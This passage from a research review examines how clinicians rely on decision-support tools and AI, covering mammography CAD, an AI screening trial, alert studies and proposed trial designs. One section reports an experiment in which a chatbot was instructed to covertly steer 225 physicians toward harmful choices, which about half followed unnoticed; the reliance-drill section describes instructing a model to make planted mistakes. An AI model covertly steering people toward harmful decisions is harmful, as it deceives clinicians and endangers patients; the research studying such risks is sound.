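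Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, addressed two remaining objections, that the earlier mammograms were on film and that radiologists were still learning to use computer-aided detection (CAD). They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The table also gives separate results for 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall.

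| Radiologists | Sensitivity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | Specificity without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The second row comes closest in this literature to field evidence of automation bias. The same radiologists found significantly fewer cancers, in the statistical sense, when they had the software. They may have relaxed when it marked nothing. In an earlier reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, Stephen Taplin and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had left them unmarked.

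Lehman and colleagues call this a subgroup result, and it is based on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average rate, those would include roughly 230 cancers, so the gap of 6.3 percentage points amounts to about 15 women. Many of the radiologists used CAD at one site but not at another, and the sites could have differed in other ways.

CAD did better in a randomised trial in England. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader with CAD to the usual two readers in a trial of 31,057 women, and the two methods found virtually the same share of cancers. The American studies made a different comparison, which reduces the conflict between the results. American radiologists usually read alone, so those studies compared one reader with CAD to one without.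 The English trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it couldn't show how much of the result was due to the software.

Radiologists seem to have trusted CAD both too little and too much. They had to dismiss thousands of false marks, which probably made it easier to dismiss a true one, and they may have taken an unmarked image as a sign that all was well. The early optimists overlooked both problems because they studied what the software could detect and only assumed how people would respond. Experiments on biased advice do measure people's responses, but they could still miss habits that form over thousands of mammograms.

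### The Swedish trial of newer software

Newer software has done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI helped radiologists find cancer and sorted examinations for reading by one radiologist or two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

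Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that mammography screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings, often because screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The 12% drop was not statistically significant, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

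This is strong evidence that a good tool can improve screening in real clinics, but much weaker evidence about the effects of biased advice. The researchers didn't control when the AI was wrong, and the published averages don't show what radiologists did in those cases. Suppose the AI raised sensitivity by 8 percentage points for 95% of the women with cancer and lowered it by 18 points for the other 5%. The average gain would be 6.7 points, the same as in the trial.

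The researchers looked for uneven effects. Sensitivity was higher with AI at every age and every level of breast density, and in women with extremely dense breasts it rose from 60% to 71.1%. This makes a bias against those groups unlikely. But researchers can only check groups they think of and record, so they could miss a bias that affects, for example, women with a rare type of tumour or women whose images came from one older machine.

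The sorting could also make a bias more harmful. If the software wrongly rates a group of women as low risk, their mammograms are more likely to go to one radiologist instead of two. An experiment in which every participant reads every case with the same advice would not include this loss of a second reader, so it could understate the harm.

### Reliance in everyday care

Outside breast screening, field studies have often found clinicians ignoring software. Karen Nanji, Sarah Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode about 53% of drug alerts. Reviewers judged only about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Clinicians evidently don't always defer to software. But a drug alert interrupts them after they have placed an order, so ignoring it is easier than reconsidering the order,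 whereas the easy response to a ready-made diagnosis is to accept it.

Even accurate alerts may not help patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Perry Wilson, Melissa Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 6,030 patients in six US hospitals whose kidney function had suddenly worsened. Clinicians received an alert about the injury for half of these patients. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

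The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, which may be partly due to chance because those two hospitals treated only about an eighth of the patients. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that an alert will help patients just because it seems sensible.

The design of a tool affects how clinicians respond to it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks notes in the background and interrupts the clinician only when it detects a possibly serious problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

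These clinicians recorded their own view before the tool commented on it, which experiments suggest may offer some protection against wrong advice. The study can't confirm this because every clinician with the tool worked in that order, and nobody planted errors in the advice. It does show that clinicians took enough of the good advice to make fewer mistakes overall. A separate analysis of the visits where the tool was wrong would be more informative about over-reliance.

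Two other studies suggest that working with AI can change how clinicians decide without it. Jethro Kwong and colleagues studied clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions about kidney obstruction in children. Vicente and Matute describe the result as an unintended change in the group's decisions. Kwong's team believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. This resembles inherited bias, but in people doing their real job. Such learning could help patients if the model's criteria are good, but it could also spread a model's bias to cases the model never assessed. The study can't show how common this is because it covered only one group.

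The other study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to highlight adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

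The fall of six percentage points is larger than chance would easily explain, but the AI may not have caused it. The centres had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier, and the patients who had unaided procedures after the AI was introduced may have differed from those who had them before. If the AI was responsible, the most likely reason is that doctors had come to rely on its highlights to direct their attention, which would be a loss of skill rather than the adoption of a machine's errors.

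The 2026 research on how clinicians respond to wrong advice still consists mainly of experiments. In one of the most alarming, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries to make a series of decisions about anonymised cases from their field, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician unknowingly consulted the same AI model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other.

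Physicians made the harmful choice in 2% of the targeted decisions with the helpful version and 49% with the harmful one. Clinical experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two of the 225 physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

These physicians did much worse than those in Festor and colleagues' intensive care simulation, who stopped most of the unsafe doses they saw. The form of the advice may explain the difference, since a chatbot can produce a new argument each time a physician hesitates, whereas the simulation showed a fixed dose on a screen. But this chatbot was instructed to mislead, and a model with an unintended bias might drop its wrong suggestion as soon as a physician questioned it. And since no patient depended on these answers, the experiment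 doesn't show what the same physicians would do on their own wards.

### A software fault in child welfare

The clearest field evidence on wrong advice comes from outside medicine. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. For some time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

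In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used a fault in a scoring tool as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that creates experiment-like conditions. They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

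This method avoids one of the main obstacles to field research. When staff don't investigate a case, nobody can know for certain whether the child was in danger. The researchers only needed to know what score a working tool would have shown.

The result is good evidence that people can resist wrong advice at work, where they face real consequences. The staff had advantages over participants in a typical experiment. They heard details from the caller and could look up the family's records, either of which could contradict the score. They had also handled such reports before they had the tool.

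The result's implications for biased medical advice are less clear. The correct score in this study is the one the model would have given without the fault, so any bias the model had learned from past cases would count as correct. Faulty inputs may also produce scores that visibly clash with a family's history, whereas a learned bias can agree with the records because it came from them. Staff who were less likely to follow wrong scores still followed some of them.

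### Planting errors safely

Since researchers can't wait for every kind of tool to develop a fault, they can instead plant errors and stop them before they do harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations do this routinely, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly worsens an AI's output by editing it or by instructing the model to make mistakes. People pass if they notice and reject the errors.

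The investigator first chooses an error to plant that is serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would catch it. The investigator then assesses the risk and chooses between an unannounced drill at work, which is more realistic, and one in a training environment, which is safer. After the drill, the organisation checks whether anyone acted on the bad advice, repairs any harm, and explains to staff what happened. It might then respond with a warning, a course, or a change in how people work.

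One example from Hunter and colleagues is a hospital where AI drafts replies to patients' emails. As a drill, an investigator could put a medical mistake in a draft and see whether the doctor corrects it before sending. The drill is safe only if something stops an uncorrected email from reaching the patient. Hunter and colleagues also suggest keeping drills away from emergencies and letting some doctors suspend them, and they accept that the risk will always be too high in some settings.

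Drills have side effects too. Staff who expect a trick may become anxious or begin to reject good advice. Some may switch to AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Frequent drills would also change what they measure. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and investigators add an error to another 1%, staff meet twice as many errors and may check more carefully.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. To measure this, an investigator would also need to have doctors judge similar cases without AI advice.

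The method Evans and colleagues used to study missed cancers could solve the safety problem in radiology. The mammograms they planted did not belong to current patients, and the team kept the results out of official records. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, a message explained that the case was part of the study. All the radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case during routine reading. Researchers could use this method to add wrong AI advice to some planted cases and learn how radiologists respond during a normal working day. It would be harder to use on a ward, where doctors see patients in person.

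### Natural experiments and planned introductions

Hospitals could learn more from software faults if they kept the records needed to repeat the child-welfare analysis: the output that clinicians saw, the version of the software that produced it, and the inputs needed to recalculate it. Many software updates would be just as useful to study. If a new version corrects an underestimate of heart disease in women, researchers can compare how doctors treated similar women shortly before and after the change. They would have to check that nothing else, such as staffing or guidelines, changed in the same week.

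A hospital group can measure the effect of a new tool by introducing it to its hospitals in a random order. During the rollout, some hospitals have the tool and others don't yet, so researchers can separate its effect from a seasonal rise in flu or a general improvement in care. Staggering the introduction adds little work, since few hospital groups could install a tool everywhere on the same day. However, the comparison measures the effect of the whole tool, including its good advice.

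To find out what happens when the tool is wrong, hospitals can at first store its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. Researchers can later compare decisions on cases where the wrong advice was visible with decisions on cases where it was hidden.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design for studying repeated exposure that also staggers the start, then takes the tool away from some clinicians at random times. This would separate the tool's immediate effect from the further effect of habituation. If a tool helps at first but habituation cancels the gain, a hospital might look for ways to keep clinicians alert. If it does harm at first but the harm fades as clinicians learn its weaknesses, better training before the launch might be enough. A trial that reported only an overall effect of zero would not distinguish these cases from a tool that nobody uses.

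Researchers could learn what the colonoscopy study could not show by studying the clinicians who lose the tool. They could compare these clinicians' unaided work with that of colleagues who had never used the tool, in the same months and under the same workload. If the tool had a known bias, researchers could also look for that specific error after the advice stopped, to distinguish inherited bias from a general loss of skill.

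Some of the design's assumptions would be hard to meet in a hospital. The software has to stay the same throughout the trial, although vendors often update their products. A clinician's decisions also must not depend on whether a colleague has the tool. In a shared office, a doctor without the tool could ask a colleague who has it what it recommended. Randomising whole departments would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need many departments.

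### One protocol in both settings

None of these designs directly tests how well a particular experiment predicts practice. Researchers would have to run the same protocol in both a laboratory and a clinic to test that. Evans and colleagues came close to doing this for unaided reading, and adding machine advice would be a fairly small step.

Radiologists at a screening service could agree to receive planted mammograms over a long period without knowing when they would appear. Some of the planted cases, chosen at random, would come with no advice and others with wrong advice. The same radiologists would later read comparable cases in a laboratory. The researchers could divide the cases into two matched sets and show each radiologist one set in the clinic and the other in the laboratory, so that no one would remember a case from the earlier reading.

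The comparison without advice is essential, because the setting can change accuracy by itself. Suppose the study produced these results.

| Setting | Correct without advice | Correct with wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Clinic | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

The laboratory would have understated the harm from wrong advice by five percentage points. Looking only at the readings with wrong advice would make the understatement seem larger, because the gap between laboratory and clinic on those readings would be 15 percentage points, and ten of those points would have been there without any advice.

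To study bias rather than scattered error, the researchers could give wrong advice mainly on one kind of case, such as women with dense breasts, and mostly correct advice on the rest. They could then see whether radiologists noticed the pattern over months of work, and whether they made the same errors in cases without advice. They would also need to protect real patients from any habit the radiologists picked up, for example by having a second reader without access to the advice check every real mammogram from the affected group during the study.

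Such a study could still not show exactly why the two settings differed, since errors would be rarer in the clinic and the radiologists there would believe the patients were real. Evans and colleagues considered matching the cancer rate in the two settings but found it impractical. Using the true rate in the laboratory would require thousands of extra normal mammograms, and everyone in the clinic would notice at once if half the cases had cancer. Researchers could at least vary how often the advice is wrong in the laboratory, for instance from one case in two to one in 20, and see whether the results move closer to those from the clinic.

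The study's size would depend on how precise an answer a hospital needs. With results like those in the table, researchers would need about 2,700 readings in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two losses. For a 20-point difference, about 170 readings in each condition would be enough, which would mean planting 340 cases in the clinic. Evans and colleagues planted 100 cases in nine months. At that pace, one hospital would take two and a half years, and four hospitals sharing a bank of cases would take about eight months.
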